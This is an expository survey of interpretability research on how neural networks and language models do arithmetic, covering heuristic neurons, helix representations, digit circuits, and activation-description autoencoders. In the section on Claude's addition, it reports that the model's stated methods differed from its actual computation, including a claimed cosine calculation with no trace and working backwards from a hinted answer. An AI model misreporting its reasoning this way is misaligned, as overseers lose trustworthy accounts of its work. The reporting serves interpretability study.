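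One question can allow several methods. If a sequence contains "dp = p" and "dc = c" and ends with "dp =", the network could copy the first fact. It could also infer from the second that d is the identity, the element that changes nothing. The researchers therefore made a separate set of sequences for each of five possible mechanisms. They removed earlier copies of the final fact from all but the first set, and reversed copies from the last three:

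| Mechanism | Helpful facts in the sequence | Accuracy with 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | xy = z | 100% |
| Reversed copying | yx = z | 98% |
| Identity | A fact showing that x or y is the identity | 99% |
| Cancellation | Facts that rule out the other answers | 97% |
| Associativity | Facts that combine to give xy, such as gh = y, xg = f and fh = z | 60.2% |

Cancellation works because, in a group, multiplying an element by different elements always gives different results. Suppose the group's elements are p, e, f, a and n, and the question is "pe =". The facts pf = p, pp = e and pn = f rule out p, e and f, and ee = n rules out n, so the answer is a.

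High accuracy on one of these sets is not conclusive, because a sequence made for the identity rule might also contain enough facts to apply cancellation. Todd and colleagues therefore intervened on the network to test every mechanism except associativity.

For copying, they patched attention heads from sequences with a matching fact into sequences without one. A single head in the last layer raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head handled reversed copying, with an effect of 0.48. It copied the answer from the earlier fact even when that fact was wrong. When a sequence contained both "kc = f" and a false "kc = j", the head raised the scores of both f and j.

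The identity rule takes two steps. One head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head then lowers the score of the identity, leaving the other letter as the answer. The researchers found a direction that separates identity questions from others. Steering along it on an ordinary question made the two letters about equally likely. When they also inserted a false fact that one of the letters was the identity, the network favoured the other.

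For cancellation, they looked for one subspace that holds the group's elements and another that holds the eliminated answers. Patching the first gave the predicted new answer in 99.8% of cases, and patching the second also worked very well. This is weaker evidence than the copying result because they trained both subspaces to produce those answers, as in DAS. But probes could also read from the first subspace which letters belonged to the group.

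The same network therefore uses different mechanisms on different questions, and some of these mechanisms share a component. When both an exact and a reversed copy are available, the copying head attends to the exact one. Programs implementing the five mechanisms could account for nearly all of the network's performance on ordinary sequences, mostly through copying. On sequences where neither kind of copying was possible, cancellation and the identity rule accounted for most of its performance. Copying on one set of problems is thus little evidence of what a network does on another.

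### How many explanations fit one network

In these disputes, researchers compared a few proposed explanations. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used a network small enough to search for every possible explanation. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true, but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is true, then whether only the second is, and returns true if either holds. The researchers listed 56 such formulas.

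They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that solve the task on their own, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

The function a neuron appears to compute can depend on the threshold researchers use to read it. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true, and 2 when both are true. If researchers count any value above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes whether at least one input is true. If they set the threshold at 1.5, it computes whether both are.

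The second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like their intermediate values under patching. It found 159 different matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that many algorithms can fit a network if the maps are allowed to be arbitrarily complex, and this complete search found that both candidates fit a real network.

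As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced both numbers, though the reduction levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

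These totals probably exaggerate the problem for arithmetic. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise added in training, compared with 3,481 for modular addition with p = 59, so an explanation of XOR has few opportunities to fail. Many of the explanations also differ only in which neurons they include. But the two XOR algorithms have different intermediate steps, and a perfect IIA did not distinguish between them.

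One response is to judge explanations by more than circuit size, because several circuits may tie for smallest, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. They also suggest testing it against several criteria at once. The accuracy proofs for group multiplication are another demanding test, because an explanation that omits important details gives only a weak guarantee of the network's accuracy.

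The other response is to accept several explanations if they predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is reasonable for predicting or changing an answer, but less satisfactory for finding out whether a model computes a greatest common divisor, because one acceptable explanation might include that step and another might not.

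## Rival accounts of how language models add

Pretrained language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers disagree about what method they learn. Proposals range from many unrelated rules of thumb to a rotation of numbers around circles. The sum 38 + 45 = 83 is a useful example for comparing them because it needs a carry and most of the models studied store each of its numbers as a single token.

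### Heuristic neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models perform the four basic arithmetic operations. They patched one component at a time to see which affected the answer. A few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they held everything outside this circuit at its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the correct answer's score.

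They then patched single neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to compute the answers, and most of these respond to a simple pattern. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

When a model adds 38 + 45, one neuron might fire because the result lies between 80 and 90, another because it is odd, and another because it ends in 3. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of many answers, and 83 gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules a "bag of heuristics" because they are independent and their order doesn't matter.

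To test the idea, they silenced all the neurons that matched one pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. They also chose neurons separately for each problem, silencing ones whose patterns the problem fit. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while silencing randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it far less.

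The account does less to explain why the model sometimes gets a sum wrong. Llama had more matching neurons, on average, for problems it got wrong than for those it got right, though in the problems it got wrong these neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. A larger gap is that the account doesn't explain how a neuron recognises its pattern. For 38 + 45, a neuron that fires when the result is between 80 and 90 already depends on both numbers, so the model must have combined them in that neuron or earlier.

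### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model stores the numbers. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, the vector for a number from 0 to 99 is close to a combination of a straight line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle together make a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix:

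h(a) ≈ C × [a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. To check that the model uses this structure, they took a problem such as 21 + 45, replaced the activation at 21 with the helix's value for 38, and measured how much the model's score for the answer 83 rose. At the best layer, it rose by an average of 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activation for 38 and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

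They propose that the model then adds the angles on each circle, as in the Clock algorithm from small networks:

| Period | Angle of 38 | Angle of 45 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 216° | 0° | 216° | It leaves 3 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 180° | 108° | It ends in 3 |
| 100 | 136.8° | 162° | 298.8° | Its last two digits are 83 |

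The straight line is still necessary, because 83 and 183 have the same position on all four circles.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine terms of the sum's helix reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than the activation's 27 main dimensions did. Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with fitted waves, which preserved about three-quarters of the performance with real inputs.

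These experiments show how the models represent the input numbers and the answer, but the rotation between them is an inference. A model that looked up 83 in a table and then encoded it on a helix would also pass the test at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that the Clock needs. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, which gets 98% of these sums right, than in GPT-J, which gets 80.5% right.

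### A rough size and an exact remainder

An earlier study had found similar periods. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, which it then solved with 99.7% accuracy. They broke down the scores that each layer contributes across all possible answers into waves. When the correct answer is 83, for example, a slow wave has one broad peak around 83, while a wave with period 10 peaks at every number ending in 3. The sum of the waves is highest at 83.

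They then filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones, meaning those with a period of about 10 or less. The model's accuracy was:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The wrong answers fit the account well. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. For 38 + 45, which is 83, that would mean an answer like 73 or 93. Without fast waves in attention, it was off by less than 6, which would mean an answer like 82 or 84.

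The fast waves seem to come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition alone, the model had no fast waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained this way reached 54% accuracy, but giving it the number vectors of a pretrained model raised this to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the exact part of the calculation mainly to attention, and Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute it to MLPs. They studied different models, so both could be right. But GPT-J has five late attention heads that pass on a helix for the answer after the MLPs have built it. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, filtering their output would remove fast waves that attention had only passed on rather than computed.

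The filtering shows that the model needs both kinds of wave, but not how it produces them from 38 and 45. Part of Zhou and colleagues' evidence for models they did not fine-tune is that 93% of GPT-J's mistakes and all of GPT-4's were off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence for waves, since a model that added column by column and dropped the carry would also be off by 10, answering 73 instead of 83.

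### One circuit per digit

*Modular Arithmetic* describes a method closer to written addition. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in a single column. A units neuron, for example, should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both have 7 + 1 in the units column. They then copied the activations of the units neurons from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should change to 573.

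Llama 3 8B switched to the predicted answer on 51% of such pairs. The rate was 33% for the tens digit and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates ranged from 15% to 34% in the 70-billion-parameter version and from 44% to 54% in OLMo 2 7B. Answers that mixed the digits in other ways became only slightly more likely, which suggests that the patch did not cause general damage. However, the circuits are very large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, so they probably include many neurons that contribute little.

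None of those sums involved a carry. On 38 + 45, the units circuit should give 3 and the tens circuit 7, and something has to turn the 7 into an 8. To test whether the units circuit does this, the researchers copied its activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. If the circuit passed on the carry, the answer should become 582. The probability of 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, rose much more than that of 582.

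So the units circuit does not seem to send a carry to the tens circuit. But the tens circuit may still compute the carry itself. The patch left the original numbers in the residual stream, and their units digits, 7 and 1, add without a carry, so a tens circuit that read those digits directly would also have produced 572.

### Looking one digit ahead

Models that write one digit per token have to predict carries before they write the digits that produce them. In 38 + 45 = 83, for example, they write the 8 before the 3. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that these models use only the next column to predict the carry. For 38 + 45, that column gives 8 + 5 = 13, so there is a carry. For 147 + 255, the next column gives 4 + 5 = 9, which produces a carry only if the units do. A model that uses only that column cannot determine whether the first digit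 is 3 or 4.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B do make more errors on these sums. When the next column did not add up to 9, both got the first digit right at least 99% of the time. When it did, Mistral was right on 77% of sums with a carry from the units and 71% of sums without one, while Gemma was right on 81% with a carry and 86% without. Llama-3, which writes three digits as one token, did not show this drop on three-digit sums. It made similar errors on six-digit sums, where it has to write one token before the next.

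Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model following this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up 10% of the time, so a model that guessed in those cases would score about 95%. The models also scored 71% to 86% on the hard sums, well above the 50% that guessing would give, so they seem to have some information about the units column, but not enough to get these sums right reliably.

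Probes also support this account. While the models were preparing the first digit, probes could identify the last digit in at most 24% of cases, where chance is about 10%. The evidence comes from errors and probes, and no intervention has tested the account. Because it describes how far ahead a model looks and doesn't explain how the model adds two digits, it could be true alongside any of the other accounts.

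### A sum on which the accounts differ

The other accounts differ most clearly over how the last digit and the rest of the answer fit together. Suppose researchers could change the last digit of 38 inside the model without changing its rough size or its tens digit. Two such changes would separate three of the possibilities:

| How the model adds | 8 becomes 1 | 8 becomes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| By columns, passing on the carry | 76 | 79 |
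| With separate digit circuits, leaving the tens digit at 8 | 86 | 89 |
| With circles or waves, choosing the number nearest 83 that has the right last digit | 86 | 79 |

The bag of heuristics makes no definite prediction here. A neuron for results from 80 to 90 would favour 89 over 79, but a neuron for results from 75 to 85 would favour 79, so a researcher would have to list the neurons that fire before making a prediction.

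The carry test in *Modular Arithmetic* comes close to this experiment. When the last digit of 578 is changed to 2, the nearest number ending in 2 is 582, but the model favoured 572, which supports the separate-digits account. However, the researchers averaged over 200 pairs, and in many of them the nearest match would have kept the original tens digit anyway. Using only pairs where the two accounts predict different answers would distinguish between them better.

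### Adding in base 10 to find a month

Models also arrange things other than numbers in circles. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, stores the months in a circle, with January next to December. *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that, to find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around the circle, which would be addition modulo 12.

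The model's mistakes are an early hint that it doesn't add months by moving around a circle, which should be no harder when the path passes December. The model was always right when the month's number plus the number of months to add came to 12 or less. It was right 68% of the time for totals from 13 to 24, and 31% of the time for totals from 25 to 36.

The researchers used DAS to find where the model combines the two inputs. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month at the last token without changing the number of months. For example, moving "October" from another question into "two months after April" should give December, and these patches had an IIA of 93.4%. Patches that changed only the number of months had an IIA of 97.5%. After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while patching the answer worked in 85.2% of cases. The same layer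 combined the inputs in questions about weekdays and hours, and in ordinary sums.

This suggests that the model uses one mechanism for all four tasks, but it doesn't show that the mechanism works with numbers. To test that, the researchers copied the relevant part of the layer 18 activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, expecting the model to answer February. This patch succeeded about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. The equivalent patches for weekdays and hours worked at least 40% of the time.

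Patching in the other direction is more revealing. The researchers copied activations from prompts such as "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. If the model had added 8 and 6 in base 10, it should then answer 14, whereas addition modulo 12 would leave only 2 or February to copy. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave the total predicted by base-10 addition or that total plus 100, such as 114. The patch also distinguished totals of 3 and 15, which both mean March, and it never made the model more likely to name a month.

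The extra 100 makes sense if the model represents the total on circles with periods of up to 100, where 14 and 114 coincide. Totals of months never reach 100, so the task doesn't require the model to distinguish the two.

On questions Llama got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the patch still produced the correct total (here 30) in 63% of cases. The error therefore often comes from converting the total to a month.

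DAS can find directions that the model does not normally use, but this is a smaller concern here because the researchers trained the subspaces on each task separately and never trained them to turn a month into a number or a number into a month. The weekday results are less clear. Patches gave totals that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5, while another experiment worked best when Saturday was counted as 0. The researchers say they do not understand how Llama numbers the weekdays.

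### The 28 shared neurons

The researchers then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output lies largely in the subspace that holds the answer to ordinary sums. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Using the same criterion, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

They silenced the 28 neurons, and then did the reverse, silencing every other neuron in that MLP. For questions that add no more than one full cycle, the accuracies were:

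| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in that MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

Accuracy without the 28 neurons is still well above chance, which is 8.3% for months, so other neurons must contribute. On ordinary sums, using only the 28 neurons caused extra errors, mostly when both numbers were large. The researchers think they missed some neurons with long periods.

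The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron's output can be pictured as an arrow in a plane, which is longer when the neuron is more active. The arrows add up to one that points to the answer, though no single arrow need do so. For 18 + 4, the arrows in the period-5 group add up to one that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Silencing just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability to the months on either side of the answer, which are even-numbered when the answer is odd-numbered and vice versa.

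Each neuron in this model multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. Multiplying them could supply the kind of product that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. But on ordinary sums both readings mix the two numbers, so it is less clear how the multiplication works.

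The researchers also tried to steer the model's answers. They trained probes on ordinary sums to find the circle for each period, then used the directions they found to set a new total in the other tasks. Changing the total for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Steering worked on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their normal size, and it largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January".

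A change that large may produce states the model never reaches on its own, so the steering is weaker evidence than the patches, which copy activations at their normal size. The size of the change also suggests that later layers use information about the total that these circles do not capture. How those layers turn 14 into February is still unknown.

### Heuristics and circles in the same neurons

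The 28 neurons fit two of the accounts. A neuron that fires on totals of 3, 13 and 23 is both a heuristic neuron for results ending in 3 and a neuron that follows a wave with period 10. In a small, informal check, *Modular Arithmetic* also found a link to digit circuits, with a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit.

For addition, the accounts probably describe many of the same neurons at different levels. The heuristic account describes when a single neuron fires, and the circles explain why a set of such neurons produces one consistent answer. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J, so researchers could check this directly by comparing the two teams' lists of important neurons.

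The overlap is unlikely to be complete. If the neuron for results from 150 to 180 follows a wave with period 100, it should fire again from 250 to 280. If it doesn't, either "between 150 and 180" is the better description or the wave has a much longer period than any in the helix. Some heuristics, such as firing when the two operands are equal, do not correspond to any wave in the result. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism, which is consistent with the fitted waves failing to preserve a quarter of GPT-J's performance.

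### Whether a bag of heuristics is an algorithm

A bag of heuristics has the intermediate values and final rule that an algorithm needs. The intermediate values are facts such as "the result is odd", and the rule is to add up the scores for each possible answer and choose the answer with the highest total. McCracken and colleagues describe modular addition in small networks in much the same way, and they call it an algorithm.

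Nikankin and colleagues deny only that the model has a single robust procedure that works for all numbers, and they cite its errors as evidence. Errors alone do not show this, because a model can also make them by carrying out a sound procedure imprecisely. For example, Llama reached the correct total of 30 for twenty months after October but still named the wrong month.

If the heuristics are regular, so that the neurons treat every last digit in the same way, someone who knows the scheme can predict the model's behaviour on new sums. If each neuron instead covers its own irregular set of cases, predicting the answer requires the full list of cases. The 28 neurons look fairly regular, and a set chosen using ordinary sums also mattered for calculations with months and hours. The other layers may be less regular.

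The same question arises for the greatest common divisor, which a model might find with a bag of heuristics and not with Euclid's method.

### Symbols, word problems and code

Most of this evidence comes from bare sums such as "38+45=". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons compute the sum when it appears in a story or in Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in three Llama models by how much patching each neuron changed the answer.

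The lists overlapped most, relative to their length, when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format. A layer of Llama-3-8B has about 14,000 neurons, so three random lists of 100 would almost never have even one neuron in common.

Naganna and colleagues report that the shared neurons are both necessary and sufficient for the late part of the calculation. To test sufficiency, they fixed the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards at their average values but left attention and the earlier layers intact. The result therefore does not cover the steps that extract the numbers from a story. Those steps seem to differ between formats, since the stripped-down Llama that Mamidanna and colleagues built could add bare numbers but almost never solved problems in stories or code.

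Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. But both runs involve the same numbers, so the activations copied from late neurons already carry the right answer. The experiment shows that these neurons can deliver an answer in any of the formats. The original failure could still have begun earlier, for instance if the model extracted the wrong numbers from the story.

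The 28 neurons from *Arithmetic in the Wild* also mattered for reworded questions. Silencing them reduced accuracy from 95% to 50% on a new version of the weekday question and from 51% to 34% on a question about the month of a birthday. With only the 28 active in that MLP, accuracy on both questions stayed about the same or rose slightly, but accuracy on a question about the time of a flight fell from 39% to 20%, so the flight question depends more on other neurons in the layer.

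Changing the operation matters more than the effect of changing the wording might suggest. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. *Modular Arithmetic* found that the 100 most digit-sensitive neurons per layer for addition and for subtraction overlapped by only 9% to 20%, depending on the column. A circuit found for addition is therefore a poor guide to how the same model subtracts, and probably a worse guide to how it finds a least common multiple.

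Tokenisation also limits how far these results apply. The models in the heuristic, helix and month studies encode each whole number as a single token, at least up to a few hundred. Qwen3.6-27B, in which "gcd" appeared, reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, so it needs extra steps to combine the digits of 27 and 90 before it can use either number.

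## Explanations in words and the calculation they describe

Unlike a single token such as "gcd", a sentence can state a whole procedure, which researchers can compare step by step with the model's calculation. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers asked how it got this, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, but they found a different method inside the model.

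### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The researchers built an attribution graph for the sum from the features of a second network, which they had trained to imitate the outputs of Claude's MLP layers. Only a few of these features are active on any one input. To see what the features respond to, they also ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

One path in the graph estimates the size of the answer, while another works out its last digit:

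| Path | What it reads | How it combines them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Roughly how large each number is | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | 6 + 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The features themselves look much like the heuristic neurons in Llama and GPT-J.

The middle column is there for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up a contribution from each number and becomes active only if the total is positive. Suppose that one feature could detect every sum of 5 directly, so that it was active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If p is the contribution of the first number and q that of the second, then:

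[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model needs an intermediate step, such as a feature for a specific pair of digits.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in Claude itself. Reversing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98, which has the tens digit of 95 and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

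A test on a journal reference worked better. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when Claude was about to write the year of the journal's volume 36. The year before the first volume ended in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the year Claude wrote from 1995 to 1998, as predicted.

These interventions give good evidence that the last digit has its own path, but they do not rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also produces a carry and written addition would give 98 as well. A better test would change the 9 in 59 to a 0. Written addition would then give 86, because 6 + 0 produces no carry, while separate paths would give 96, the number nearest 92 that ends in 6. For now, the main evidence against carrying is that the size features respond to approximate totals.

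The graph describes the imitating network more directly than it describes Claude, and that network could produce similar outputs by different steps. When the researchers made matching changes in both networks, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The method also holds Claude's attention patterns fixed, so the graph does not explain how they arise. Anthropic estimates that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

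Claude's explanation of addition differs from its calculation because it learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to add without such help. "Carry the 1" may therefore be a phrase that Claude learned to associate with addition, as "gcd" may be with least-common-multiple problems.

Other explanations do match the calculation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps included the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that step. But when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of the calculation. If the question included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer.

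### Describing an activation in sentences

Researchers can also train a model to describe activations directly, without asking the original model to explain itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two modified copies of the model they want to study:

1. They take the residual stream h at one layer and token position.
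2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a token's usual vector and writes a few short passages about it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only this text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a good estimate, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

They measure success as the share of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

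share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

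Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can score well without being true, because it only has to identify the activation. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, the second could be false without lowering the score.

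The same could happen with two descriptions of a model finding the least common multiple of 27 and 90, one in which it divides the numbers' product by their greatest common divisor and another in which it lists multiples. If the reconstructor relied only on the problem and the two numbers, both descriptions would score equally well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much a claim's truth affects the reconstruction by deleting single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy. Deleting false claims related to the text also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the activation. All these claims were about the text the model had read, so the test does not show how well the reconstructor detects false claims about a calculation.

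In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the rate rose in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. They trace part of the problem to the reconstructor producing only a single estimate. If one description implies that a number is either −1 or 1, and another implies that it is somewhere in between, the best single guess may be 0 for both, so both would give the same reconstruction. Rewarding descriptions for information about the whole range of possible activations slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

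*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) raises the related concern that reversing a claim in a description may affect the reconstructor more or less than the corresponding change affects the model.

Interventions provide a more independent check. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of its activation to be about a mouse. They rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then steered Claude along the difference. About half the time, Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

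They also found an arithmetic case in which a description correctly pointed to where an answer came from. Claude had to solve a problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and was using that answer. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends with 91" were already active when Claude read the problem.

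But neither method showed how Claude calculated 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their descriptions cover what an activation contains at one point and cannot currently reveal the algorithm a model uses.

### Substitute problems in Qwen's multiplication

An independent researcher tried to find such an algorithm anyway, using the public autoencoder for layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B. This model writes its answers one digit at a time. When it multiplied 7 by 24 to get 168, the descriptions mentioned a different multiplication for each digit:

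| Digit Qwen was about to write | Multiplication in the description |
|---|---|
| 1, the first digit | 9 × 12 = 108 |
| 6, the second digit | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 8, the third digit | 12 × 14 = 168 |

In each of these examples, the substitute answer has the right digit in the right place. The same was true in 90.5% of cases across the problems tested, compared with 15% after shuffling. It could look as if Qwen finds each digit by recalling an easier multiplication.

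But the stated answers to the substitute problems were usually wrong, which would be odd if Qwen were recalling memorized multiplications. The description "2 × 8 = 16" may help the reconstructor only by indicating that the model is multiplying and is about to write a 6. Changing the description to "4 × 4 = 16" could test this. If the reconstructed activation hardly changed, the 2 and the 8 would contribute little to the reconstruction.

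The researcher instead changed the digit in a description, for example by replacing every 6 with a 7, then rebuilt the activation from the edited text and put it into Qwen. Qwen wrote the new digit in only about 5% of cases. Steering along the difference between the two versions also seldom worked, and usually broke Qwen's output before it produced the intended digit.

The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could also be doing the multiplication itself. To check this, the researcher looked at 137 steps where Qwen wrote a wrong digit. The description contained that wrong digit in 88 of them (64%) and the correct digit in only one, so the verbalizer was not simply solving the problems correctly on its own. But it began as a copy of Qwen, so it might make the same mistakes when it finishes a calculation. Some of the 137 steps may also have followed an earlier wrong digit, and the researcher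 did not analyse these separately.

### When Qwen's answer takes effect

Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied with an experiment. While Qwen was writing, he patched in activations from problems with a different answer. In some tests he averaged the activations over many problems with the same answer or the same digit, and in others he took them from a single problem.

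At layer 20, the patches almost never made Qwen give the other answer. Their effect grew from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24. The logit lens had barely started to show the answer by then, so the model's state could determine the answer before the lens showed it.

Real activations from another problem also had little effect at layer 20, so the edits would probably have failed even if the descriptions were accurate. This small effect also means that the digit in a layer 20 description was not yet controlling what Qwen wrote.

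The first researcher then trained linear probes to predict the digit. At layer 20, the probe's top guess was correct 50.8% of the time, and the correct digit was among its top three guesses 90% of the time. The verbalizer's accuracy of 90.5% is much higher than the probe's, so the verbalizer may have completed part of the calculation.

Even the probe's accuracy does not show that Qwen had started multiplying, because a probe did about as well at layer 5, where the model had probably only gathered information about the numbers. Batson therefore prefers patching, which tests information in a form that the model can use.

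### Looking for several steps at once

In a larger test, researchers checked whether descriptions could reveal the steps in a calculation that a model does without writing anything down. They gave three open models about 900 school competition problems, made them answer immediately, and read the description of the activation just before each answer. They focused on the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each solved 45.

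Coherent descriptions were rare, and many descriptions also mentioned irrelevant methods and numbers. In one promising example, for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma's description included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

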